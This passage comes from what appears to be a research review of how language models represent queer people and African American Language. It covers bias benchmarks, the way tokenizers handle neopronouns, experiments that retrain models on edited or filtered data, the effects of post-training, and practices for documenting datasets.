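score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | everything before uᵢ),

where the uᵢ are the shared words. "Transgender" and "cisgender" aren't in the sum, so a model can't do well or badly just because one of them is rarer. If the sentence about transgender people scores higher, the pair counts as stereotypical. A model's bias score is the percentage of such pairs, and 50 means no overall preference.

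The 20 models in the study averaged 66.5, meaning they rated the anti-queer version as more likely in about two pairs out of three. Scores ranged from 55.8 for a medium-sized GPT-2 to 79.8 for a small version of BART, and model size explained little of the difference. These results are dated, since the largest model had 7.1 billion parameters and none was a chatbot.

A model can have a moderate overall score but extreme scores for particular groups. The same GPT-2 scored 27.2 on pairs about transgender people and 97.3 on pairs about asexual people. Pairs about asexual people also had the worst average score across all the models, at 75.9.

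The score counts sentence pairs, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. In left-to-right models, any words before the identity term have the same probability in both sentences, so they can't affect the score. In the paper's template "I don't like [name] because they are [identity]", only the full stop could make the two versions score differently.

A high score doesn't show that the training text endorsed the stereotype. For example, articles that rebut the claim that transgender people are faking would also teach a model to associate transgender people with faking. The benchmark probably misses some stereotypes about queer people of colour, because Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented in the survey.

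### Filling in one word

*QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) tested 14 models, including chatbots such as GPT-4o, by having them finish sentences like "The neighbor is very good at" with a single word. Combining 10 subjects with 10 templates gave 100 sentences. Each was used once without a label and once with each of 30 labels, for a total of 3,100 prompts. Of the labels, 20 were queer ("lesbian", "agender") and 10 were not ("heterosexual", "cisgender man").

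The non-queer labels are there because any label might change the answer. The most frequent completions from five of the models show why that's useful:

| Model | No label | Non-queer label | Queer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | teacher | prostitute | prostitute |
| RoBERTa Base | doctor | lesbian | threat |
| DeepSeek R1 671B | teacher | teacher | person |
| GPT-4o | teacher | teacher | consultant |
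| Gemini 2.0 Flash | leader | model | person |

The middle column shows that BERT Large's top word for anyone with a stated gender or sexuality was "prostitute". Without that column, the model would seem to single out queer people.

Overall, BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, wrote the least favourable completions for queer subjects. The chatbots treated different groups more evenly. Sosto and colleagues report that the four closed models, from OpenAI and Google, tended to be most toxic about people with no label, and suggest that safety training may be a reason. However, the differences were statistically significant for only two of the four. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had their most negative scores for queer subjects on a separate measure of how respectfully a sentence treats its subject.

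Some of these measures are crude. GPT-4o wrote that "the allosexual classmate" (someone who feels sexual attraction) had earned a living as a prostitute. The sentiment software rated the word "prostitute" exactly neutral, though the toxicity classifier flagged the sentence as an insult.

The study also compared word frequencies between groups of completions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Completions for the queer and non-queer labels were 0.39 apart, while both were about 0.60 from the unlabelled ones. This suggests that adding a label changes the output more than switching between queer and non-queer labels does. However, the gap may be partly due to sample size, because each model completed only 100 unlabelled sentences, compared with 3,000 labelled ones.

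### Characters who keep talking about being queer

*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) looked at responses of 150 to 250 words, which can show what a model writes about in a way that one-word answers can't. The revised paper covers four open models: Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5. The prompts set up ordinary conversations about housing, health, work, recommendation letters and everyday life. In a typical one, the model plays a gay man whose friend asks about his holiday plans.

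Ghosal and colleagues call a representation narrow when a group gets only a limited set of stories while other groups get the full range of human experience. For example, Gemma 3 wrote about a small gathering with ageing parents when answering as a cis man, but wrote a complaint about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend" when answering as a gay man. Either answer would be fine on its own, so narrowness shows only across many responses. They collected 18,600 responses for each model in each setting.

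In Llama's conversations about housing, the words most typical of tenants with no identity label included "windows", "washing" and "machine", while those most typical of queer tenants included "inclusive", "welcoming" and "identity". Queer tenants also need repairs, and the first set of words is better suited to discussing them.

Similarly, medical conversations with queer patients focused on sexual health or gender transition, while other patients had a broader range of complaints. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask transgender patients about their transition when the patients have come for something else.

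To measure the difference, the researchers sorted the responses into topics by software and compared how often each topic came up for two groups. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

P and Q are the two groups' shares for each topic, and M is the average of P and Q. Suppose unlabelled characters talk about travel plans 90% of the time and family conflict 10% of the time, while queer characters talk about each half the time. M is then 70% travel plans and 30% family conflict, and the divergence is about 0.15. Identical shares would give 0, and groups with no topic in common would give 1.

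In every model and setting, the topics for queer characters differed from those for unlabelled characters by more than chance would explain. They also differed from those for characters labelled "straight" or "cis". This partly answers the objection that mentioning a character's sexuality in a prompt implies that it's relevant. If that were the only cause, "straight man" should have had much the same effect as "gay man".

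The problem was mildest in recommendation letters, where the letters for all three groups shared many themes. Ghosal and colleagues take this as a sign that models can avoid the problem.

They also had three LGBTQ+ raters each read a sample of everyday conversations from Gemma and Llama, with the identity words removed, and guess whether the character was queer. From the ratings, the researchers estimated that 38% of Gemma's queer characters and 74% of Llama's were recognisable. These figures count "undecided" as a guess of queer, but counting it as a guess of not queer lowers them only to 37% and 70%. Most of Gemma's queer characters were therefore not recognisable as queer, and the tendency to portray queer characters narrowly varies a lot between models.

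In a third, less convincing test, a simple word-based classifier recognised texts about queer characters more often than texts about the other groups. In gpt-oss-120b's everyday conversations, for example, it recognised 79% of the queer texts and 34% of the unlabelled ones. This gap may arise partly because nearly two-thirds of the identity phrases in the study were queer, and a classifier trained on more examples of one group tends to predict that group more often. The description of the test includes no correction for this.

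It is hard to say how much queer characters should talk about being queer. Many queer people do have difficult relatives, so a model that never mentioned them would also be unrealistic. Ghosal and colleagues accept differences that reflect documented disparities in people's lives. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, because the study has no conversations by real gay men about their holidays to compare with the model's. The argument that the output is narrow is strongest for topics that have the least to do with sexuality, such as a lease or a sore throat.

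Stories that leave orientation open have a different problem, since same-sex couples hardly appear in them, as Shieh and colleagues found.

### Choosing the right pronoun

Misgendering means referring to someone with gendered words that don't match their gender. Some people, many of them non-binary, use "they" or neopronouns, which are newer sets such as xe/xem/xyr. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) tested whether models would use the pronouns a person had just stated. A test item might give Aamari's pronouns as xe/xem/xyr, then continue with "Aamari needs your history book. Could you lend it to" and a blank. The model's answer was whichever of 11 pronouns it assigned the highest probability.

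Models from seven families chose the pronoun given in the prompt 75.9% of the time when it was "he" or "she", 34.2% when it was "they" and 7.7% when it was a neopronoun. The neopronoun result is slightly below the roughly 9% expected from random choice among 11 options, because the models kept choosing familiar words instead. Accuracy for individual neopronouns ranged from 1.0% for "vi" to 18.1% for "thon", which dates from the nineteenth century.

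Names also affected the models' accuracy. When a person's pronoun was "he", the models used it correctly 92.1% of the time with a typically male name but only 34.7% of the time with a typically female one. A transgender man who had kept a typically female birth name could therefore expect the wrong pronoun about two times in three, even after stating the right one.

Examples in the prompt helped in some cases. With 20 examples, which few users would supply, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 64.7%, but its accuracy on "they" fell from 92.5% to 80.7%.

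None of these models had much more than 7 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants. Size alone made a large difference in one family, Meta's OPT, whose accuracy on "they" rose from 21.2% in the smallest version to 94.2% in the largest, with smaller gains on neopronouns. For all four of the newer models in *Unequal Voices*, "pronouns" was among the words most typical of queer characters, but mentioning someone's pronouns is much easier than using them correctly for a whole page.

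### How tokenizers split rare pronouns

Models' trouble with neopronouns starts with how rarely these pronouns appear in training data. Hossain and colleagues found that masculine pronouns appear 220 times as often as the "xe" set in C4. The real gap is probably wider, because many matches for neopronouns aren't pronouns. One match for the neopronoun "co" was the abbreviation for Colorado in a list of towns.

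Rarity then affects the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, until it reaches a set vocabulary size. Common words such as "her" end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several.

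Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, looked at what this does to pronouns. "Xe" itself survives whole, but its other forms don't:

| Role in the sentence | "She" set | "Xe" set |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | she | xe |
| Object | her | x + em |
| Possessive | her | x + ir |
| Reflexive | her + self | x + ir + self |

(Spellings vary, and this one has "xir" where Hossain and colleagues have "xyr".) A form of a neopronoun takes 1.87 tokens on average, compared with 1.20 for a form of "he" or "she".

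A piece such as "em" also appears in unrelated words, so a model learns a blend of all its uses. The model has to work out from very few examples that "x" followed by "em" behaves like "her". Four models from Pythia, a family of small research models trained on the Pile, chose the right "xe" pronoun less than 1% of the time. With "xe" pronouns, they also chose ungrammatical sentences that had a word such as "the" or "these" before the pronoun in 85% to 95% of cases, compared with 3% to 24% for "he" and "she". One model, continuing a text about someone called Skyler, wrote "Xir is the same as Xirself."

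Poor grammar and misgendering could both result from the pronouns' rarity rather than from the tokenizer splitting them. To separate these possible causes, Ovalle and colleagues trained the smallest model further on Wikipedia biographies, after changing the pronouns in a tenth of them to "xe" and its forms. One copy of the model kept the original tokenizer, and a second had a single new token for each form. A third also had the new tokens, but the researchers updated only its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token.

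| Version of the model | Right pronoun | Extra word before "xe" forms | Wrong form, such as "xem" for "xe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.7% | 85.0% | 78.6% |
| Original tokenizer | 14.5% | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Unbroken pronouns | 37.8% | 27.0% | 56.9% |
| Unbroken pronouns, embeddings only | 53.6% | 34.8% | 60.5% |

The second and third versions were trained on the same biographies, so the difference between them comes from the tokenizer. Changing the tokenizer more than doubled the share of correct pronouns and nearly stopped the model from writing "the xem". It made little difference to the choice between "xe" and "xem", which suggests that the way the tokenizer splits pronouns isn't the whole explanation. The highest share of correct pronouns at any setting was 58.4%, when half the biographies were changed.

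Improving accuracy on "xe" can also reduce accuracy on other pronouns. In the last version, accuracy on "he" fell from 96.8% to 85.0%. Ovalle and colleagues consider this drop acceptable in exchange for helping the group that the model served worst, but argue that the people affected should have a say in the trade-off.

A developer could apply this fix without finding new texts by non-binary authors, though it still requires sentences that contain the pronouns. Swapping pronouns in existing biographies provides these, but it adds no information about the lives of people who use "xe".

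### When nearly everyone is queer

The evidence so far suggests that models leave queer people out or write about them narrowly. Wang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they had four models from 2024 write profiles of imaginary people. Each prompt gave a first name or a demographic group and ended with a form that offered heterosexual, homosexual and bisexual as the only orientations.

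| What the prompt gave GPT-4o mini | Share made gay, lesbian or bisexual |
|---|---|
| A popular man's name | 93.0% |
| A popular woman's name | 89.4% |
| A name typical of Baby Boomers | 82% |
| The words "Baby Boomer" | 2% |
| The words "Generation X" | 52% |
| The words "Generation Z" | 98% |

The other three models also made most people queer when given only a name. The form may have influenced them, because two of its three options were queer. Choosing at random would make 67% of people gay, lesbian or bisexual. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that listing options could have this effect, but they didn't try the prompt without the list.

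They suggest two further causes, which they also didn't test. Human raters may have rewarded inclusive answers during post-training, which would fit with GPT-4o mini also making nearly everyone with a popular name politically liberal. The other suggested cause is markedness, meaning that web text names queer identities more often than straight ones.

Markedness could produce very large effects even in a model that copied its training data faithfully. Suppose that 5% of the people in a corpus are queer, and that writers state the orientation of 40% of them but of only 0.5% of straight people. Among the people whose orientation is stated, the queer share is

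(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 81%.

These invented figures show how one corpus could lead a model to write love stories almost entirely about a man and a woman and also to tick "bisexual" on most forms. Writers mostly mention sexual orientation when someone is queer, so straight couples appear in stories without a label, but a model filling in a form has to choose one. Neither result measures the share of queer people in the training data.

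A model can write about many queer people and still cover them poorly. GPT-4o mini described 60% of the people with men's names as homosexual and 33% as bisexual. Of the 500 descriptions it wrote for women's names, 89.4% were of bisexual women and none were of lesbians.

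## Does the training data cause these outputs?

Training data causes at least some of these outputs. When researchers edited or filtered a corpus and retrained a model on it, the model's gender stereotypes weakened, its toxic output fell, or it got worse at predicting African American Language (AAL). But there is hardly any experimental evidence on why models write narrowly about queer people or cast a character named Maria as the struggling student. Post-training also clearly shapes some of what chatbots write about race.

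Three kinds of evidence can link training data to a model's outputs. The weakest is a correlation, in which a model shows the same bias as its corpus. Comparing models trained on different corpora gives stronger evidence, but two corpora usually differ in many ways at once. The strongest evidence comes from changing one feature of the data and retraining the same model, keeping everything else the same.

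### Matching a model to its corpus

Dodge and colleagues looked for a correlation in C4. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering version of T5, on 294,000 questions that each compared people from two of 15 ethnic groups. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together, then asked which of them was a bad driver. The questions gave no evidence for either answer, so an unbiased model should choose each group equally often. UnifiedQA was strongly biased in favour of Jewish people and against Arab people.

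C4 has a similar imbalance. Of the positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in New York Times articles, at 4.5 percentage points, and absent in articles from Al Jazeera.

Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have "not shown a causal link" between these word counts and the model's answers. The match is also weak evidence of a correlation, because it involves only one pair of groups and would occur by chance half the time. Comparing sentiment with the model's preferences across all 15 groups would have been more convincing. Positive words near a group's name are also a poor measure of the writer's attitude, as the earlier examples of sentiment scores showed.

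In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison, but only of women and men. They took up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words in the sentences naming it. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations, with "homemaker" the most female at 84.8%. They then had OLMo 7B, a model trained on Dolma, continue neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". The model associated largely the same occupations with women as Dolma did.

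This is much better evidence than a single pair of groups. But in nearly any large English corpus, including Dolma, the occupations associated with women tend to be ones in which many women work. A model trained on a different corpus might therefore have matched Dolma almost as well.

### Stereotypes appear early in training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of when bias appears. It tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The models came from several families. Ten differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data, and 25 differed only in their training data.

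They used two tests built from paired sentences. StereoSet keeps the group the same and changes the description, as in "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". CrowS-Pairs usually changes the group, as in "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. On both tests, a model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length.

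In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the scores rose most steeply in the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.82% of pretraining. By then the model had processed roughly 270 billion tokens, more than all of C4 contains. The overall scores changed little afterwards, even during post-training.

Yahia and colleagues think that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. To test this, they measured how strongly each sentence's group word and description were associated in samples of the model's own corpus:

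Δ = PMI(group, stereotyped word) − PMI(group, other word)

PMI, the measure of association from the C4 audit, is applied here to words that appear within 40 words of each other. If "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as chance would predict, and "diligent" appears exactly as often as chance would predict, Δ is 1 − 0 = 1.

Untrained models showed no correlation between Δ and their preference for the stereotyped sentence. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, which was trained on a different corpus. It also held for most types of bias when each was analyzed separately. Because the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length, a model's general preference for common words is unlikely to explain the correlation.

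They also report that bias scores rose as the model got better at predicting the last word of a passage, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.96. Almost any two things a model learns early in training will correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it seems, and the word-association test is better evidence.

### The same model on different data

If word associations in the corpus produce the bias, models trained on different text should show different biases. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* by training 12 small versions of BERT. They trained four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, separately on Common Crawl text, Wikipedia, and a mixture of both.

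Language models filled in blanks after phrases such as "gay people are", and software rated how negative their 20 most likely words were. The phrases used about 50 identity terms. Models trained on Common Crawl gave the most negative completions, models trained on Wikipedia gave the least negative, and models trained on both fell in between. The Common Crawl models often suggested "stupid", "sick" and "insane", while the Wikipedia models' negative words were typically ones like "injured" and "wounded". Sentences about nearly every group were also more negative in the Common Crawl text itself than in Wikipedia.

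The intermediate result for the mixture makes it more likely that the data was responsible. The comparison can't show which feature of the data mattered, because Wikipedia differs from the web in topic, tone and format as well as in hostility. Wikipedia also wasn't better in every way. The larger Wikipedia models had stronger gender stereotypes about occupations than the smaller ones, whereas in the Common Crawl models these stereotypes seemed to weaken with size.

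Yahia and colleagues compared more realistic mixtures, using 25 data recipes toler train one model each, with about a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Removing Reddit from Dolma moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions, so whether Reddit appears to make models more racist depends on the test.

Quality filtering also had inconsistent effects:

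| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb with other Common Crawl text | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| The same, top 10% by a quality classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| The same, top 10% by that quality classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Keeping only the top tenth of the documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by about 1.9 for the other. One possible reason for the difference is that DCLM-Baseline had already gone through a similar filter. The difference could also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons.

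The ten models that differed only in their random seed had CrowS-Pairs scores from 48.8% to 52.8%, a wider gap than the 3.7 points in the filtering comparison. The standard deviation was 1.21 points across the ten seeds and 1.77 points across the 25 recipes. If the seed causes as much variation in the recipe models, it would account for nearly half of the variance between recipes, or (1.21 / 1.77)². This is a rough estimate because the seed models were smaller and trained on other data. But Yahia and colleagues tested only one seed per recipe, and most of the differences between recipes are too small to interpret.

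The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. The CrowS-Pairs score fell by about seven points when the training data was limited to the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated most educational. If the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu is typical, this type of filter also removes most of the little African American Language a corpus has. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on a stereotype test while making the model worse at understanding Black users, and the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

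### What paired sentences can't show

The scores for sexual orientation show how little a paired-sentence test can reveal. CrowS-Pairs has only 93 such pairs, so a single score has a margin of error of about ten points. Across the 25 recipes, the average was 43.1%, and no model reached 50%. Taken literally, this means every model preferred the less stereotyped sentence in most pairs. Yet Felkner and colleagues found an average of 66.5% when they tested 20 models on stereotypes that queer people had supplied.

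Differences in scoring probably explain part of the conflict. Felkner and colleagues left the identity word out of the calculation, while the CrowS-Pairs score includes it, so a rarer word can make a sentence less probable whatever the sentence claims. A score of 50% is also an unreliable neutral point. OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on sexual orientation and 20.7% on religion before any training, when it could not have learned a stereotype. An untrained model treats all tokens as about equally likely, so these scores probably came from how the tokenizer split the sentences.

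The small size of the models also limits the recipe experiments. Yahia and colleagues tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test, but the smaller models tended to favour a particular answer letter whatever the question. These models also can't write a usable cover letter or story, so the experiments don't directly show who gets the weaker role in a chatbot's stories, or whether a gay character can talk about something other than being gay.

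### Changing the data and retraining

A few researchers have edited the training data directly. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained versions of OLMo 2 and repeated a short stretch of their training on edited text. They tested the models with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", asking which person the pronoun referred to.

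The researchers chose sentences in which the model correctly linked a pronoun to a job only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for that job. They then found documents mentioning those jobs that the model had yet to train on, and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. For example, if the model interpreted "he" but not "she" correctly for developers, they changed every "he" to "she" in documents that mentioned developers. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the edited documents and another on the originals, in the same order and with the same settings. They ran each version three times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

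Training on the edited text reduced bias for both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, in models with one billion and seven billion parameters. Both copies of each model started from the same point, and their training text differed only in its pronouns, so the pronouns must have caused the difference. Some bias remained, but the edits covered only a short stretch of text, and the models had already learned from everything before it.

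Nadkarni and colleagues found the same limit when they tested facts. A model might learn that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both places, so for part of training they removed every document that mentioned both terms in a tested fact. The models learned fewer of the facts but still did far better than guessing. Counting which words appear together evidently misses much of what a model learns from, and this is probably true of stereotypes too.

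In 2023, Pythia's developers swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in pretraining. Nadkarni and colleagues report that the results of their later pronoun experiment agree with that study's. If stereotypes form in the first 7% of training and then stay level, as in the checkpoint study, the Pythia result suggests that they stay level because the later text contains the same associations as the earlier text, not because later data can't change them.

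Both experiments tested only "he" and "she". Race is much harder to edit this way, because replacing "Black" with "white" throughout a document about segregation would produce nonsense. Replacing "wife" with "husband" in a woman's blog post would make her appear straight, but it wouldn't turn the post into one that a straight woman would have written.

### Novels from different decades

Madhusudan and colleagues covered race and sexuality by changing the text used in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B on bestselling novels from one decade at a time, then had each version complete sentences 50 times. GPT-4 classified the answers. These are some of the results for Llama 3:

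| Decade of the novels | Woman's fiancé described as same-sex | Mathematician described as Black | Mathematician described as White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 2% | 28% | 20% |
| 1960s | 0% | 26% | 20% |
| 1970s | 0% | 28% | 24% |
| 1980s | 0% | 22% | 12% |
| 1990s | 6% | 28% | 20% |
| 2000s | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 2010s | 12% | 6% | 10% |

With only 50 answers per prompt, 2% is a single answer and 12% is six, so differences between neighbouring decades mean little. Pooling the decades gives a clearer result. Same-sex couples appeared in one of 200 answers from the four models trained on novels from the 1950s to the 1980s, and in 14 of 150 from the three trained on later novels. The models had the same starting point and the same prompts, so the books are the most likely reason for the increase.

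The race results are less likely to reflect what the novels contain. Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the fall in Black mathematicians, from 28% of answers to 6%, as a sign of how rarely recent fiction shows Black people in science. But it would be very surprising if 1950s bestsellers, mostly by White authors, contained more Black mathematicians than White ones. The later models also mentioned race less often overall. The mathematician was White, Black or Asian in half of the 1950s model's answers, compared with 24% of the 2010s model's. Something other than the characters in the books, such as Llama 3's earlier training, probably contributed to the 28%.

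This experiment also differs from pretraining in scale. A few dozen novels influence a model far more when it is fine-tuned on them immediately before a test than when they are mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining data. The experiment shows that a model can absorb attitudes from fiction, but not how much the novels in an ordinary corpus affect a chatbot.

### Retraining on filtered text

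The experiment closest to this subject works in reverse, by removing toxic text from the training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, which left out every document that the toxicity classifier Perspective scored above a threshold. The models then continued 100,000 passages from the web, 25 times each. The last column shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations of a harmless passage counted as toxic.

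| Perspective threshold | Documents kept | Toxic at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% |

Models trained on more strictly filtered text produced less toxic output. Perspective both filtered the text and scored the output, which could have exaggerated the improvement, but human raters also found the models trained on filtered text less toxic. So abusive text in the training data causes some of a model's abusive output.

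Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised the models' loss, or prediction error, more for tweets in AAL than for tweets in White-aligned English, and more for Wikipedia sentences about other ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about any other group, but filtering raised the loss on them the most. The unfiltered model also predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, and filtering made the ones about actresses harder to predict.

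This is direct evidence that a pretraining filter can make a model worse at handling text by and about people of colour. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered a finished model, but here only the pretraining text changed. Part of the damage may come from training on less varied text, since the strictest filter left less than a quarter of C4. A model trained on a random sample of the same size would have been a useful comparison. The loss of variety explains the differences between groups less well, unless the model's performance on text about some groups was already easier to damage.

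Loss can also miss serious bias. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter on a model's output always accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's attempts, it can raise the loss per token on a document of n tokens by at most

−(1/n) ln ε.

Suppose a filter lets through only one in 100 passages that mention lesbians. On a 100-token passage, the loss would rise by at most ln(100) / 100, or about 0.05 per token. That looks negligible, but users would hardly ever see a lesbian character. A small rise in loss therefore doesn't rule out a problem, although a large rise is good evidence of one.

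The study found that 30.2% of the strictest model's supposedly toxic continuations contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the high-scoring continuations from heavily filtered models to be harmless. A developer who relied on the automatic scores might therefore filter more text about gay people to fix a problem that was mostly in the classifier. The study did not measure loss on text about queer people.

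### Has anyone put the deleted text back?

No published study appears to have restored the queer or AAL text that filters delete, retrained a model on it and measured the result. The closest is Ovalle and colleagues' experiment with "xe" pronouns, which showed that adding examples of a rare word can help. But those examples came from edited biographies, not from writing by people who use "xe".

Dodge and colleagues host C4 both with and without its blocklist, so researchers already have the materials for a restoration experiment. Training one model on each version wouldn't be enough, because the blocklist removed a great deal of pornography as well as ordinary writing, and a change in how a model describes lesbians could come from either. Researchers would need to restore only the harmless documents, train on the same total amount of text each time, and repeat the training with several seeds.

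Researchers who restored the deleted documents might still see no effect on AAL, because those that Deas and colleagues counted as AAL would make up only about 0.04% of the restored corpus. A null result would show that this blocklist matters little for AAL, but it would leave open whether the shortage of AAL in the corpus as a whole is harmful.

### Do models exaggerate what they read?

A model might amplify the bias in its training text. Thaler and colleagues measured how far the split between female and male words for each occupation was from even, on a scale where 0 means an even split and 0.5 means only one gender. The training corpus, Dolma, averaged 0.25, and the output of OLMo 7B averaged 0.35. These averages are equivalent to a 75–25 split in the corpus and an 85–15 split in the output.

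The way software picks words can't be the main reason for the amplification here, although it is a common explanation. If "he" has a 70% probability and the software always takes the most likely word, "he" appears every time. But Thaler and colleagues tried four ways of picking words, including sampling in proportion to the probabilities, and the choice made little difference.

The measurement may have contributed to the apparent exaggeration. The researchers counted individual words in Dolma, but for the model's output they counted whole responses and discarded any that contained both male and female words. Suppose that 70% of gendered words are male in both the corpus and the output, and that each response contains two of them, chosen independently. Then 49% of responses are entirely male and 9% are entirely female, so 49 / 58, or 84%, of the responses counted are male. The model would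 seem to exaggerate even though its share of male words matched the corpus exactly. Real responses often use the same pronoun throughout, which would make the distortion smaller.

### Post-training

OLMo's post-trained versions behaved very differently from the original model. The version trained on human-style preferences wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, the reverse of Dolma's imbalance. Its post-training data contained more male words than female ones, but the answers labelled as better were more balanced than those labelled as worse, which may have taught the model to favour women. Thaler and colleagues also had to phrase the prompts as questions for these versions, so the wording could explain part of the change.

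This seems to conflict with Yahia and colleagues' finding that post-training barely changes bias. Besides comparing scores, they disrupted a model's internal representation of the group word, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored one part of the original calculation at a time to see which parts brought the preference back. The same parts did so before and after post-training, and restoring them with values from the other version of the model worked almost as well as using the model's own values.

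The two findings are compatible because Yahia and colleagues measured which of two given sentences a model assigns the higher probability, while Thaler and colleagues measured what it writes when asked. Post-training could change a model's usual answers while leaving the underlying associations mostly intact. Hofmann and colleagues' results fit this account, since GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did but associated AAL with nearly the same negative traits.

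Post-training is also the more plausible explanation when a model's bias is the opposite of the bias in its pretraining data. Sentences about Black people were more negative than others in every corpus that researchers compared, yet all 19 models in Törnberg's study rated applicants with Black names as more hireable, a result that nothing known about the pretraining data would predict.

### Annotators and prompts

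Post-training can introduce bias as well as hide it. Developers often use a reward model, which is trained on people's preferences to score possible answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for AAL than for White Mainstream English. They often scored AAL texts lower, and they favoured standard English replies even to prompts in AAL. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn to avoid AAL even if its pretraining corpus had contained plenty of it.

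However, a reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model, so its bias against AAL could come from the pretraining corpus, the annotators, or both. Separating these causes would require using the same preference data to train reward models that start from language models pretrained on different corpora.

For toxicity classifiers, there is better evidence that the labels are responsible. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned their 12 models to recognise toxic comments, and all 12 wrongly flagged harmless sentences containing "gay", "queer" or "homosexual" at unusually high rates. Pretraining on Common Crawl rather than Wikipedia made no difference. The likely reason is sampling bias in the labelled comments. Cleaning the pretraining corpus wouldn't fix a classifier like this, and a developer who used it to filter the next corpus would pass the error on to that corpus.

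Developers also give chatbots hidden instructions, called system prompts, which could make a model mention diversity more often or avoid certain subjects. These developer prompts can't explain the results for open models that researchers ran with their own prompts. Instructions also seem to have limited control over bias. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told a GPT model and a Qwen model to ignore race and gender when making decisions about people. This only partly reduced the biases, and both models still favoured Black people. Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger, and in some cases a model that had favoured a group began to disfavour it.

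## What do developers disclose about their data?

The companies behind the leading chatbots publish almost nothing about how people of colour or queer people appear in their training data. European law now requires them to describe that data in general terms, but they can fill in the required form without counting any group. Developers of open corpora don't always count groups either, but anyone can download their text and do the count.

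### Datasheets and data statements

In 2018, two teams proposed standard ways to document a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, and how its makers collected and cleaned it. One question is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, and how large each one is.

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements specifically for language datasets. A data statement describes the language variety, the situation in which people produced the language, and the demographics of the speakers and annotators. For a small collection of interviews, it might specify African American Language (AAL) spoken by young adults in Atlanta, where an ordinary description would just give "English".

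Both formats work best when a dataset's makers know who contributed to it, but makers rarely know this for web text or even for a book collection such as BookCorpus.

### Three levels of documentation

For web corpora, Dodge and colleagues propose documenting the metadata (such as each page's website and date), the text that the corpus includes, and the text that its filters excluded. Their own audit of C4 shows what each level can add about AAL:

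| Level | What it can show about AAL | Finding for C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Which websites the text comes from, and when it appeared | Patents, news and Wikipedia are the most common sources |
| Included text | How much AAL the corpus contains | 0.07% of documents |
| Excluded text | How much AAL a filter removed | The blocklist removed 42% of AAL documents and 6.2% of White-aligned ones |

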